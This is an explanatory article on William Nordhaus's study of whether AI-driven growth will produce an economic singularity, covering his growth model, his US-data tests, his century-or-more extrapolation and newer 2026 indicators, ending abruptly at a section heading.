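# William Nordhaus's conclusion that an economic singularity is not near, and his estimate of a century or more

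## The question Nordhaus asked and the growth model behind his answer

In 2015 the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked whether progress in computing and artificial intelligence would soon make economic growth accelerate sharply, and concluded from US data that it would not. Two of the trends he examined did suggest an acceleration, but when he extrapolated them, it was roughly a century or more away.

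Nordhaus made his name in climate economics. He shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics with Paul Romer, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2018) credited Nordhaus with bringing nature into economic analysis and Romer with bringing in knowledge. Nordhaus built DICE, a model that links carbon emissions, the climate and economic growth. Economists also knew him for growth accounting, as Roberts (2026) notes in *William Nordhaus*. Growth accounting divides a country's growth into the parts due to more labor, more capital and a remainder due to innovation. Before he took up the question of a singularity, he had published a history of the cost of computing across two centuries. He died on 30 October 2026, aged 85, and Yohe (2026), in *Remembering William D. Nordhaus*, gives a colleague's account of his life.

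The paper has three main versions. Nordhaus (2015), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, is a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organization. Nordhaus (2017) is a revision that replaced it under the same title, and Nordhaus (2021) is the article published in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. The blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints the article's opening pages, in which he still finds that a singularity is "not near" but calls this a "tentative conclusion". The growth model and the numbers in its simulation are the same in 2015 and 2017, but the tests on US data differ, so a count of passed and failed tests means little unless the version is given.

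Nordhaus defines the Singularity as the time when economic growth, driven by information technology, passes 20 percent a year. At that rate output doubles in under four years, whereas at 2 percent it takes about 35. Computer scientists tend to use "singularity" to mean the point at which machines surpass people in nearly every intellectual task. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this in 1965: a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Nordhaus describes this idea at length, but he tries to date only the economic event. In principle, machines could outthink everyone while growth stayed at 2 percent, if production still depended on things that thinking could not supply.

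### Why cheaper computing is not enough

People who expect economic growth to accelerate usually start from the falling price of computing, and Nordhaus did not dispute their figures. He estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. But he objected that this does not necessarily imply faster growth in the whole economy, which "does not run on bits alone". People cannot eat what their phones produce, and making almost anything takes labor, energy and materials, which he called "stuff", as well as information.

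Growth in one sector therefore adds to overall growth only in proportion to the sector's share of spending. Nordhaus estimated that computers made up about 2 percent of US consumption in 2000. A sector of that size improving by 10 percent a year adds about a fifth of a percentage point to consumption growth. For computing to drive growth in the whole economy, its share has to rise a great deal. Whether it rises depends on how readily people and firms replace other things with information as information gets cheaper.

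Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a household spends equal amounts on rice and potatoes, and the price of rice halves. If the household doubles the amount of rice it buys relative to potatoes, its elasticity of substitution is one, and its spending still splits evenly. If it quadruples that ratio, the elasticity is two, and rice makes up two thirds of its spending. If it raises the ratio by only about 40 percent, the elasticity is one half, and rice falls to about 41 percent of spending, even though the household eats more of it relative to potatoes. So as a good keeps getting cheaper, its share of the budget grows toward the whole if the elasticity stays above one and shrinks toward zero if it stays below one.

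Nordhaus works through the example of computers, whose price had been falling by about 10 percent a year relative to other consumption. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share of spending should grow by about 2.5 percent a year, from 2.0 percent to 2.6 percent in a decade. He reports that this almost exactly matches what happened. Even with elastic demand, a product that gets cheaper at this pace and starts with a small share of spending increases that share slowly.

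There is also a limit to how much substitution by consumers can raise growth. As information takes up more of the household budget, consumption growth approaches but doesn't exceed the growth rate of the information sector. In the example, that limit is 10 percent a year, half the rate required for the Singularity. In 2015 Nordhaus wrote that a Singularity could arise from either consumption or production, but by 2017 he held that only substitution in production could make growth rise without bound. The model below is about production.

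### The supply-side model

Nordhaus takes a standard textbook growth model and modifies it in one respect. The economy makes a single good, which people can either consume or install as capital. It uses two inputs. One is information capital, meaning computers, communications equipment, software and similar assets. The other he calls labor, though it stands in for every input that is not information capital, and it grows slowly, at a constant rate n. All technical progress takes the form of better information capital. If K is the quantity of that capital and A its efficiency, production depends on the product AK:

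Y = F(AK, L)

Here Y is output, L is labor, and A rises at a constant and rapid rate h. People save a fixed fraction s of output and invest it, while a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year. The change in the capital stock is then

dK/dt = sY − δK

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, sY/K − δ. Output growth is a weighted average of the growth of effective capital and the growth of labor:

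g(Y) = β(h + sY/K − δ) + (1 − β)n

The weight β is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. Nobody can observe it directly, but in a perfectly competitive economy it equals the capital share, the part of national income that does not go to workers as pay. Nordhaus uses that share in place of β in his tests. As information capital improves, β may fall, hold steady or rise, depending on the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labor.

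In the first case, the elasticity is below one. Information capital becomes abundant and cheap, but production still needs labor in nearly the old proportions, so labor becomes the bottleneck and β shrinks toward zero. Output growth falls to n, the growth rate of labor, and output per person stops growing. However fast computers improve, the improvement eventually becomes irrelevant to the economy. The result is this bleak partly because the model has no source of progress other than information capital.

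With an elasticity of exactly one, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, the capital share β never changes. Capital and output eventually grow at the same constant rate, n + hβ/(1 − β). If the capital share were one third and information capital improved by 10 percent a year, output would grow by 5 percent a year on top of the growth of labor. That would be fast for any rich country, but growth would not accelerate.

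Acceleration needs an elasticity that stays above one. Firms then shift toward information capital faster than its price falls, β rises toward one, and labor's weight in the growth equation disappears. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, so that Y = cAK for some constant c. The ratio Y/K is then cA, which rises at the rate h, and the growth equation reduces to

g(Y) = h − δ + s(Y/K)

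In an ordinary growth model, capital grows faster than labor and each additional unit yields less, so a fixed savings rate adds a smaller percentage to the capital stock each year and growth levels off. In this model, each unit of capital yields more output than it did the year before, so the same savings rate adds a larger percentage each year, and the new capital is also better than the old. Suppose, using round numbers that are not Nordhaus's, that h is 10 percent, depreciation is 5 percent, the savings rate is 20 percent, and output is half the size of the capital stock. Growth starts at 15 percent a year. The last term in the equation doubles about every seven years, so growth reaches about 25 percent after seven years, 45 percent after fourteen, and 85 percent after twenty-one.

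Nordhaus disagrees here with Herbert Simon, the economist and computing pioneer whose 1965 analysis of automation he started from. Simon expected computers to be able to do anything a person can do, yet he predicted a "not greatly accelerated" rise in productivity. He showed that under competition a new technology must raise wages, the return on capital, or both. He also expected the supply of capital to expand easily enough to keep its return roughly constant, so he concluded that almost all the gain would go to workers. That last step treats capital's share of income as nearly fixed, which Nordhaus calls a mistake. Nordhaus thought that if computers could do whatever people do, productivity would probably accelerate a great deal.

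### The simulation

The third result surprised Nordhaus enough that he checked it numerically, to see whether it was an error or would take millennia to appear. He held labor constant, let capital improve by 10 percent a year, and set the elasticity of substitution at 1.25. The simulated economy shows little dramatic change for decades, but after about 70 years its growth rate exceeds 200 percent a year, the top of his chart. Growth passes 20 percent at about the time the capital share passes 80 percent, a pairing he uses later when he extrapolates from US data.

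Wages also soar, growing by 200 percent a year by year 80, even though workers' share of income is heading toward zero. Nordhaus describes a cake of which capital gets nearly all, while the crumbs left for labor grow at a phenomenal rate. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is constant and the workforce is fixed, competitive wages grow at the growth rate of output divided by the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1.25, wages grow four fifths as fast as output, so they keep falling further behind it even as their own growth accelerates.

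Nordhaus chose the simulation's inputs to get "a flavor for the dynamics", and its year zero corresponds to no calendar year, so the 70 years is not a forecast. He notes that slower growth of effective capital would greatly delay the acceleration. The elasticity matters even more, because the acceleration never comes if it is one or below, and his own review of the evidence put it close to one for capital as a whole. His estimate of a century or more comes from a separate exercise, in which he extended actual US trends.

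### Growth without limit, output without infinity

Nordhaus describes growth in the third case as "unbounded", meaning that the growth rate rises without limit. The rate eventually increases exponentially, so output follows a double exponential, the exponential of an exponential. This curve is extremely steep, but output is still finite at every date.

Other models do reach infinity in a finite time. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, defines a singularity as a moment at which the level of development becomes infinite. In his model, human engineers at first improve AI exponentially. Once AI matches them, it takes over their job, and its percentage growth rate becomes proportional to its own level. If A now stands for the level of AI, the equation is dA/dt = kA². The solution becomes infinite after about 12 years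 if processor performance doubles every 18 months and human intelligence is set at 100 times the current level of AI. Kendiukhov offers those numbers only as an illustration, and treats the infinity as a mathematical marker for a change of regime.

The outcome depends on how strong that feedback is. If the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of AI's level, Kendiukhov's model also produces a double exponential and never reaches infinity. He remarks that Nordhaus did not distinguish the two kinds of singularity. That is true, but Nordhaus's growth equation clearly produces the kind that never reaches infinity. No date on such a curve stands out as the moment of the Singularity, so he had to choose a growth threshold, such as 20 percent, to define it.

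In Nordhaus's model, a richer economy buys more information capital, but the rate h at which that capital improves is set outside the model. Romer's growth models instead treat knowledge as something the economy produces, and if inventive effort has increasing returns, the growth rate in these models can go to infinity. Nordhaus did not take this approach because productivity growth had not accelerated in recent years and because he thought it implausible that research would escape diminishing returns. His model therefore leaves out the feedback Good described, in which better machines speed up the design of the next ones.

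## How the tests produced "not near" and a century or more

If an economy is heading for Nordhaus's Singularity, signs should appear long before growth reaches 20 percent a year. Information capital should substitute readily for labor, productivity growth should rise, capital should take a growing share of income, the quantity of capital should grow faster than output, and computers and software should make up more and more of the capital stock. Nordhaus checked these predictions against US data and hoped the tests would let economists keep a "running scoreboard". In the 2021 article, as reprinted in *Professor Nordhaus*, he presents them as a source of "early warning signs".

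In Nordhaus's 2015 working paper, five of seven tests were negative and two were positive. In the 2017 revision, he counted six tests on the production side, four of them negative or ambiguous and two "weakly positive". The results below are from the 2017 revision. The 2021 article shares at least some of its material. The article's archive, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), holds files with the same names as the simulation and industry productivity files cited in 2017, and *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a paper on growth theory, attributes the same assumptions about capital and labor to the article. The article's count of passed and failed tests is less certain. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes seven tests to it, five of them negative, but the tests he describes, which cover real wages and the price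 of capital, resemble those of 2015.

| Test (2017 revision) | Result | Main number | Time until growth passes 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one | Ambiguous | Estimates from 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014 | None given |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Negative | 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14, below the 1950s peak | None given |
| Rising capital share | Positive | Up 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | 100 years, plus or minus 20 |
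| Accelerating rise in the capital-output ratio | Negative | Ratio fell by 0.2 percent a year in 2000–12 | None given |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive | Information processing equipment rose from 1.8 to 3.7 percent, and intellectual property from 2.8 to 6.4 percent, in 1960–2012 | More than 100 years |
| Rising productivity growth outside information technology | Negative | No general acceleration between 1987–2000 and 2000–14 | None given |

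### The negative and ambiguous tests

The elasticity of substitution matters most, and the evidence on it is the least clear. Nordhaus cites earlier estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor that range from 0.7 for US manufacturing, by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, to about 1.25, by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman. He used 1.25 in his simulation. His own estimates for US businesses also fall above and below one. When he assumed that technical change favored neither capital nor labor, he got 1.08 for 1948–2014 and 1.19 for 1965–2014. When he allowed for a steady bias in technical change, the estimates dropped to 0.66 and 0.83. Capital's share of income can rise because firms substitute capital for labor easily or because new technology favors capital, and it is hard to tell which from the data.

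The model requires the elasticity of information capital rather than of capital in general. Nordhaus estimated this from changes in the prices and shares of different kinds of capital. For 1929–2015, he got 1.57 for information processing equipment and 3.46 for intellectual property, which includes software and research. But for 2000–15, he got only 0.71 for information processing equipment and 0.60 for computers alone. Computers kept getting cheaper, but their share of the capital stock fell. These estimates compare one kind of capital with the rest, so they are only indirect evidence on whether computers can replace workers.

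The evidence on productivity is clearer. The growth rate of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that added labor and capital don't explain, rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and fell after 1970. Nordhaus points out that faster productivity growth would have been weak evidence for a Singularity, because it could have come from something other than computing. Its absence is stronger evidence against one, since the model cannot produce a Singularity without it. Wages should also accelerate in the model, but their growth slowed. After inflation, private business wages grew by 2.6 percent a year in the 1990s and by 1.5 percent a year in 2000–13.

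The capital-output ratio is the quantity of capital, adjusted for quality, divided by the quantity of output. As computers improve, this ratio should rise faster and faster. Instead it fell by 0.5 percent a year in 1960–90, 1.2 percent in the 1990s and 0.2 percent in 2000–12. Information capital grew faster than output, but by a shrinking margin. The ratio of software to output rose by 18.2 percent a year in 1960–90, 10.2 percent in the 1990s and 3.2 percent in 2000–12. Nordhaus concluded that information capital was still too small a part of total capital to raise the overall ratio.

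Nordhaus also tested the demand side, which he left out of his count of six because substitution by consumers cannot produce a Singularity in his sense. He used US data on 89 categories of consumption going back to 1929. Categories whose relative prices fell tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information products as a group gained share while their prices fell, but the pattern was not consistent. From 1990 to 2012, the share of spending on internet services grew by about 25 percent a year, while the share for video equipment shrank even though its relative price fell by 11 percent a year.

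### Whether official statistics miss the growth

Most of these tests depend on official measures of output and prices. In 2015 Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that these measures were missing an explosion of productivity from new devices and apps, saying "we don't have a good way to measure it". If he was right, growth could already have been accelerating without showing up in the data.

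Nordhaus agreed that statisticians understate some of the gains. His example is the phone camera, which cost about $20 to include in an iPhone 6 but took pictures as good as a separate camera's, which might cost $100 to $200. The number of photos taken worldwide had risen about twentyfold. He estimated the benefit to consumers at roughly $25 billion in 2015, or 10 percent of what Americans spent on phones, telecommunications and internet access. That is a large error for one product group, but the group made up only 2.3 percent of consumer spending.

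His main reply is that businesses buy most information technology. In 2002 they bought 77 percent of it, and consumers bought 23 percent. Suppose an airline uses underpriced internet services to fill more of its seats. The statistics may miss the improvement in the internet services, but they still count the extra passengers, so the gain appears as higher productivity at the airline. Errors in measuring what businesses buy therefore tend to assign productivity growth to the wrong industry, but the national total still includes it.

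That leaves the technology consumers buy, about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus supposes that the statistics understate its productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year, which he calls "surely an upper bound", and concludes that they would then understate national productivity growth by 0.025 percentage points a year. This is an arithmetic slip, because 2.5 percent of 10 points is 0.25 points. It appears in both the 2015 working paper and the 2017 revision. The same appendix does a similar calculation correctly, finding that an error of 2 points a year on telecommunications, which has a similar weight in spending, adds 0.05 points to consumption growth.

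The correction weakens Nordhaus's remark that the error "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown, but not his conclusion that a singularity is not near. An error of 0.25 points would be a quarter of the 1.0 percent a year he reports for 2000–14. Correcting it would still leave productivity growth at about 1.25 percent, far below growth near 20 percent a year. To hide an acceleration, the error would have to keep getting larger, because correcting a constant error adds the same amount to growth in every period.

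Nordhaus then looked for hidden gains in industries that use information technology. If statisticians were badly underestimating the improvement in computers, they would also be underestimating the inputs of airlines, railroads and factories, and productivity in those industries would seem to surge. He found no general surge between 1987 and 2014. Productivity grew by 7.6 percent a year in computer and electronics manufacturing and by 2.7 percent in air transportation, the next fastest industry. Productivity growth did speed up in some industries after 2000, but these included oil and gas extraction as well as data processing.

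This is reasonable evidence against large hidden gains in industries such as steel or farming, whose output is easy to measure. As Nordhaus acknowledges, it is weaker for finance and health care, where statisticians struggle to measure output. It also cannot detect benefits that reach consumers without passing through another industry. Nordhaus responds that these have a small weight in GDP.

### Extrapolating capital's share of income

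Two trends did point toward a Singularity, and Nordhaus estimated a century or more by extending them into the future. He took the endpoint from his simulation, in which growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent.

In the US data, capital's share was about 40 percent at the end of his series in 2015, and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. The remaining 40 points at that pace would take

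40 / 0.47 ≈ 85 years

which gives 2100. Nordhaus adds a margin of 20 years either way, depending on which years the regression covers. His summary table rounds the wait up to 100 years, so the "century" in his conclusion is a little longer than his own sum.

The margin makes the estimate look more certain than it is. It covers waits of 65 to 105 years, based on trends of roughly 0.6 to 0.4 points a year. But the same regression table gives a trend of only 0.19 points a year when measured from 1990. At that rate the wait is about 210 years, and the share reaches 80 percent around 2225. Starting the trend ten years earlier therefore moves the date by more than a century. The trend for businesses outside farming also depends on the starting year, at 0.42 points a year since 2000 and 0.21 since 1990.

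The wait may be even longer, because each regression also includes a slightly negative trend for the whole period since 1948. If the 0.19 is a change from that trend, as the table's description suggests, the net rise is 0.16 points a year and the wait is 250 years. With the same adjustment, the estimate from 2000 rises only from 85 years to 89.

Nordhaus called this kind of projection "clearly a primitive exercise", and thought the measured rise in capital's share was probably an upper bound on the true rise. He also did not know why the share was rising, so he could not connect the rise to computing.

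### Extrapolating information capital

The other positive test concerns the makeup of the capital stock, which should be almost entirely information capital near a Singularity. Nordhaus extrapolated the growth in information capital's share from 1960 to 2012 and found that it would not reach 80 percent within a century. He gave no exact date for reaching that level, but his figures allow a rough estimate.

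Information processing equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012, an increase in their share of about 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, the share would reach 80 percent after about 137 years, around 2150. If the share instead kept rising by its average of about 0.11 percentage points a year, reaching 80 percent would take about 660 years.

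Neither path is very realistic. Growth at a constant percentage would eventually push the share past 100 percent, and a straight line ignores that a new technology can spread faster once it is established. A more natural assumption is that the ratio of information capital to all other capital grows at a constant rate. The share then follows an S-shaped curve and reaches 80 percent after about 220 years.

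All of these projections rely on growth that mostly happened before 1990. The combined share was 9.1 percent that year and rose by only one point in the next 22 years. At the percentage growth rate of 1990–2012, it would take more than 400 years to reach 80 percent. A narrower measure, information processing equipment plus software, rose from 1.8 percent in 1960 to 5.2 percent in 1990, but only to 5.3 percent by 2012. The trend safely supports an estimate of "more than 100 years," but that estimate gives little idea of how much more.

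### Checking the extrapolations against the model

Both extrapolations take the 80 percent threshold from the simulation but apply it to different quantities. In the model, all capital is information capital, and its share of national income has to reach 80 percent. The first extrapolation uses the share of income from all capital, including buildings and ordinary machinery. The second uses information capital's share of the capital stock.

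The right quantity is information capital's share of income, which can be estimated roughly. If information capital was 10 percent of the capital stock, capital earned 40 percent of income, and every kind of capital earned the same return, information capital earned about 4 percent of income. The true share was probably higher, because computers and software wear out quickly and must earn back their cost sooner, but it was still far below the 40 percent with which Nordhaus started his calculation.

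The model also does not imply a straight line. Nordhaus did not publish the following calculation, but it uses the standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. If β is capital's share of income, AK is effective capital, L is labor and b is a constant, then

β / (1 − β) = b(AK / L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The left side is the ratio of capital's share to labor's. When capital's share rises from 40 to 80 percent, this ratio goes from two thirds to four, a sixfold rise. Effective capital per worker therefore has to increase by a factor of

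6^(σ/(σ − 1))

An elasticity of 1.25 gives an exponent of 5 and a required increase of about 7,800-fold, while an elasticity of 2 gives an exponent of 2 and a required increase of 36-fold. The table converts these factors into years, assuming that effective capital per worker grows by 10 percent a year.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective capital per worker to go from 40 to 80 percent | Years needed from 40 percent | Years needed from 4 percent |
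|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 363 million-fold | 207 | 527 |
| 1.25 | 7,776-fold | 94 | 239 |
| 2 | 36-fold | 38 | 96 |

The wait depends heavily on the elasticity, which Nordhaus found the hardest number to estimate. His estimates for the long periods, without a bias in technical change, lie between about 1.1 and 1.2, and within that range a small difference in the elasticity changes the wait by decades.

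Projecting capital's share along a straight line introduces little error if the share starts at 40 percent. If effective capital per worker grows steadily, the share follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50 percent. A share that starts at 40 percent and initially rises by 0.47 points a year would reach 80 percent after about 91 years on this curve and 85 years on a straight line. The straight line is much less accurate for a share that starts at 4 or 10 percent, because the curve is still nearly flat there. In the full model, investment speeds up, so the share also climbs faster than this S-curve, and an extrapolation of past trends omits that acceleration.

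Another problem with the threshold is that an 80 percent capital share does not by itself make an economy grow by 20 percent a year. In the model, with a constant workforce, output growth equals capital's share multiplied by the growth of effective capital. At an 80 percent share, effective capital therefore has to grow by 25 percent a year for output to grow by 20 percent. In the simulation it does, because capital improves by 10 percent a year and investment adds the other 15. In the US data, the quantity of capital was growing slightly more slowly than output. If capital's share reached 80 percent in 2100 while effective capital grew by, say, 4 percent a year, output would grow by only about 3 percent. If effective capital grew much faster, output growth could pass 20 percent well before capital's share reached 80 percent.

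## What Nordhaus left open, and what his indicators show now

In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus wrote that the Singularity was not near "as of today", and the data behind that judgment end between 2012 and 2015.

### How far he trusted the evidence

Nordhaus based his most specific date on the rise in capital's share of income, but he thought the rise supported faster growth only "at the raw data level". His broad measure of capital income includes depreciation, mineral royalties, interest and the income of self-employed people, part of which is pay for their work. When it covers the whole economy, it also includes income from government capital and the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. He cited Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, and also Matthew Rognlie, for the suspicion that mismeasurement or housing explains much of the rise. If housing explains it, the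 trend has little to do with computers, and extending it to 80 percent is not evidence about a Singularity.

Nordhaus wrote that the data on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor "speak softly if at all". He also saw no reason for the elasticity to stay constant, and his estimates are higher for recent decades than for earlier ones. The highest, for 1965–2014, is 1.27, with a standard error of 0.17, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.94 to 1.59. If we again assume that effective capital per worker grows by 10 percent a year, capital's share would rise from 40 to 80 percent in about 50 years at the top of that interval, but would never reach 80 percent at the bottom.

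### Why he did not dismiss the possibility

An early reader of the paper objected that machines already fly and do the hardest calculations without having made people obsolete. The reader added that businesses take years or decades to learn to use a new technology, and that computers had barely affected carpentry. Nordhaus replied that steam, electricity and online shopping multiply what a worker can do, while AI might replace the intelligence that makes the worker necessary. For example, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going to none, as with a drone, makes it infinite.

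Another reason for doubt is that new tasks keep appearing. In a 2016 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, firms automate existing tasks while innovation creates more complex ones, which people do better than machines. Nordhaus accepted that by the time AI had mastered the tasks of 2016, there would be a new list. But he argued that superintelligent machines would take over the work of automation and automate tasks faster than new ones arose.

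This argument needs a further step, because the same machines could also invent new tasks faster. Those new tasks would protect workers only if people did them better or more cheaply than machines, which is doubtful if the machines outperform people in nearly every field. Nordhaus called the reasoning "highly speculative".

Nordhaus did not think physical limits settled the question either. All production needs some energy and materials, but the amounts needed can fall as output rises. He estimated that the energy needed for a computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion between ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and a modern desktop. This shows how much efficiency can improve in computing, but it is weaker evidence about food or steel, because those products are themselves made of matter.

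Nordhaus left open how readily information could replace human effort across the whole economy. AI would have to lay hands on patients, read bedtime stories to children and select presidential candidates, as well as calculate and play chess. He expected at least one human occupation to survive, working out how to protect people from the machines. Beyond that, he thought it unlikely that anyone could settle the question in advance. He got his "century or more" by extending two trends, and the 2017 revision gives no probability for a Singularity at any date, so we can't infer from his estimate how likely he thought an earlier one was.

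### The warning signals

Nordhaus called the shift of almost all income to the owners of capital the "euthanasia of the laboring classes", adapting a phrase Keynes had used about people who live on interest. Whether most people shared in the new wealth would depend on politics, taxes, benefits and inheritance. He thought people would have time to prepare, because the change was far off and would "flash warning signals".

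That claim fits his simulation, in which capital's share rises for decades before growth passes 20 percent a year. Later writers dispute whether the warnings would come in time. Nordhaus also suggested a smaller test based on warfare. If machines were replacing soldiers, pay should make up a shrinking share of US defense output, but that share had risen slightly over the previous two decades.

Interest rates are another possible signal, but Nordhaus's text and his model conflict on which way they would move. He wrote that the return on capital and real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. But in his growth equation for the accelerating case, output per unit of capital rises without limit, and the return on capital rises with it. So in his model, high real interest rates would accompany a Singularity.

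### The tests on newer data

Recent quarterly statistics can update Nordhaus's scoreboard for productivity, capital's share and wages. They do not measure the capital stock, which requires the Bureau of Economic Analysis's fixed-asset accounts, so the entries below for the two capital tests are still Nordhaus's own.

| Indicator | Nordhaus's figure | Newer figure | Direction since the paper | Is AI a shown cause? |
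|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Total factor productivity, 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Labor productivity, 2.1 percent a year from late 2019 to mid-2026 | Up from the previous business cycle, back to the average since 1947 | No |
| Capital's share of income | About 40 percent in 2015 | 47.2 percent in nonfarm business, second quarter of 2026 | Up by about 0.4 points a year | No |
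| Real wage growth | 1.5 percent a year in 2000–13 | About −1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026 | Down | No |
| Capital-output ratio | Fell by 0.2 percent a year in 2000–12 | Not updated | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Information capital's share of the capital stock | 10.1 percent in 2012 | Not updated | Not assessed | Not assessed |

#### Productivity

Labor productivity growth has recovered since the paper, but only to its historical average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm business grew by 2.1 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026. It grew by 1.5 percent a year over the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, and has averaged 2.1 percent since 1947. Labor productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, so these figures are not comparable with Nordhaus's 1.0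 percent for total factor productivity, but he expected an approaching Singularity to show up in one measure or the other.

His data ended in the middle of the slow period, so this test looks somewhat less negative now than it did then. But his model predicts that productivity growth will keep rising, and it has recently fallen. Across all businesses, including farms, it was 3.0 percent in 2024, 2.2 percent in 2025 and 2.1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

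Productivity in nonfarm business grew faster in the third quarter, at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Single quarters vary too much to show a trend. Over the full year to that quarter, productivity grew 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Total output in the sector, which is closer to what Nordhaus's definition concerns, has grown by 2.5 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with his threshold of 20 percent.

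None of this shows that AI caused the recovery. The current business cycle began before chatbots came into wide use, and the bureau notes that many things affect productivity, including technology, investment, the use of existing capacity, management and workers' effort. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, sees signs of a structural shift because output has kept growing while hours worked have barely changed. It does not settle on a cause, but its possible explanations include efficiency gains and better allocation of existing workers.

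Manufacturing offers a rough version of Nordhaus's test for hidden gains in industries that use information technology. Manufacturing output per hour has grown by only 0.5 percent a year since the end of 2019, so there is no sign of a surge there.

#### Capital's share of income

Capital's share has kept rising at roughly the pace Nordhaus measured. Labor's share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The other 47.2 percent is capital income in Nordhaus's broad sense. Labor's share was 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*), so capital's share has risen by about 11 percentage points in 26 years, or 0.42 points a year.

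The figure for 2000 comes from older data, which later revisions may have changed. As a check, the bureau's August 2026 release provides figures from a single data set. Since 2017, labor costs per unit of business output have risen by 24 percent and the price of that output by 32 percent. Labor's share has therefore fallen by about 6 percent, again roughly 0.4 percentage points a year.

Repeating Nordhaus's extrapolation from the 2026 level gives

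(80 − 47.2) / 0.42 ≈ 78 years

or about 2104, compared with his estimate of 2100. The match is partly luck, because he used the whole economy and this calculation uses nonfarm business. Still, the years of AI progress since his data ended have hardly moved the date.

A shorter trend would give a very different answer. Labor's share fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026. If it kept falling that fast, capital's share would reach 80 percent in about nine years. But rising prices contributed five times as much to that drop as rising productivity did. The growth of labor's share equals the growth of hourly pay minus the growth of both productivity and output prices. In the bureau's first estimate for the second quarter, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7 percent, productivity at 1.4 percent and prices at 7.0 percent.

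Labor's share of business output kept falling in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9 percent, according to FRED's *Business Sector* (2026), a series in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Productivity was growing faster by then and probably contributed more to the decline.

A broader measure also shows workers' share of income falling. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which pay and benefits make up less than half of gross domestic income. This measure covers the whole economy and is not comparable with the bureau's 52.8 percent.

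Homeowners' assumed rents, one of the explanations Nordhaus raised, cannot account for the record low because the bureau's business figures exclude owner-occupied housing. Mismeasurement is harder to rule out, because the bureau cannot observe what self-employed people earn for their work and assumes they earn the same per hour as employees.

Some other explanations for capital's rising share have nothing to do with computing. GDN Online reported in August 2026 that weaker unions and globalization had helped push labor's share down for decades. Profit margins may matter too. If firms gain the power to raise prices further above their costs, capital's share rises even if their machines become no more useful. Crosby cites official figures showing that corporate profits rose by 9 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

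#### Wages

Wages help distinguish Nordhaus's mechanism from some of these alternatives, because in his model pay rises even as workers' share of income shrinks. From 2017 to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour in the business sector rose by 20 percent, while hourly pay rose by about 13 percent relative to the prices businesses charge. In the model, with an elasticity of 1.25, pay would have risen by about 16 percent. The longer record is therefore compatible with his mechanism, although rising profit margins could produce the same gap between output and pay.

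The latest year fits the model less well. Output per hour rose by 2.1 percent, which in the model would raise pay by about 1.7 percent, but hourly pay fell by about 1 percent relative to business prices. One year of high inflation does not refute the model, but labor's share fell along with real pay, which is not the pattern Nordhaus told economists to watch for.

#### The capital stock and the data-center boom

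For his two capital tests, Nordhaus measured the stock of capital, which is what remains after years of investment and wear. Spending on data centers and software is a flow of investment, so it is not enough to show whether either test is met. The difference between stock and flow is large for equipment that wears out quickly.

Suppose information capital makes up 10 units of a total capital stock of 100, and a quarter of it wears out each year. Firms must spend 2.5 units a year to maintain it. If they permanently double that spending, information capital rises to 12.5 units after a year and levels off at 20. If other capital stays unchanged, information capital's share of the total rises from 10 to 18 percent. To hold the share at 80 percent, firms would have to spend 90 units a year, 36 times the original amount. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how an investment boom can look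 enormous while the economy remains far from Nordhaus's threshold.

Part of the spending on data centers also goes to buildings and power supply, which Nordhaus did not count as information capital. He measured information capital's share by its current cost, so falling prices can lower the share even as the quantity grows. From 1990 to 2012, the quantity of computers grew much faster than output, yet their share of the capital stock's value fell from 0.7 to 0.5 percent. If AI chips keep getting cheaper, a boom in them could likewise raise the capital-output ratio, which uses quantities adjusted for quality, much more than it raises information capital's share.

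## How later writers have read the conclusion

Later writers mostly accept that Nordhaus's indicators gave little sign of a Singularity. They disagree about how far ahead such indicators are useful for forecasting, and some derive runaway growth from a mechanism he did not test.

### Evidence against a near Singularity

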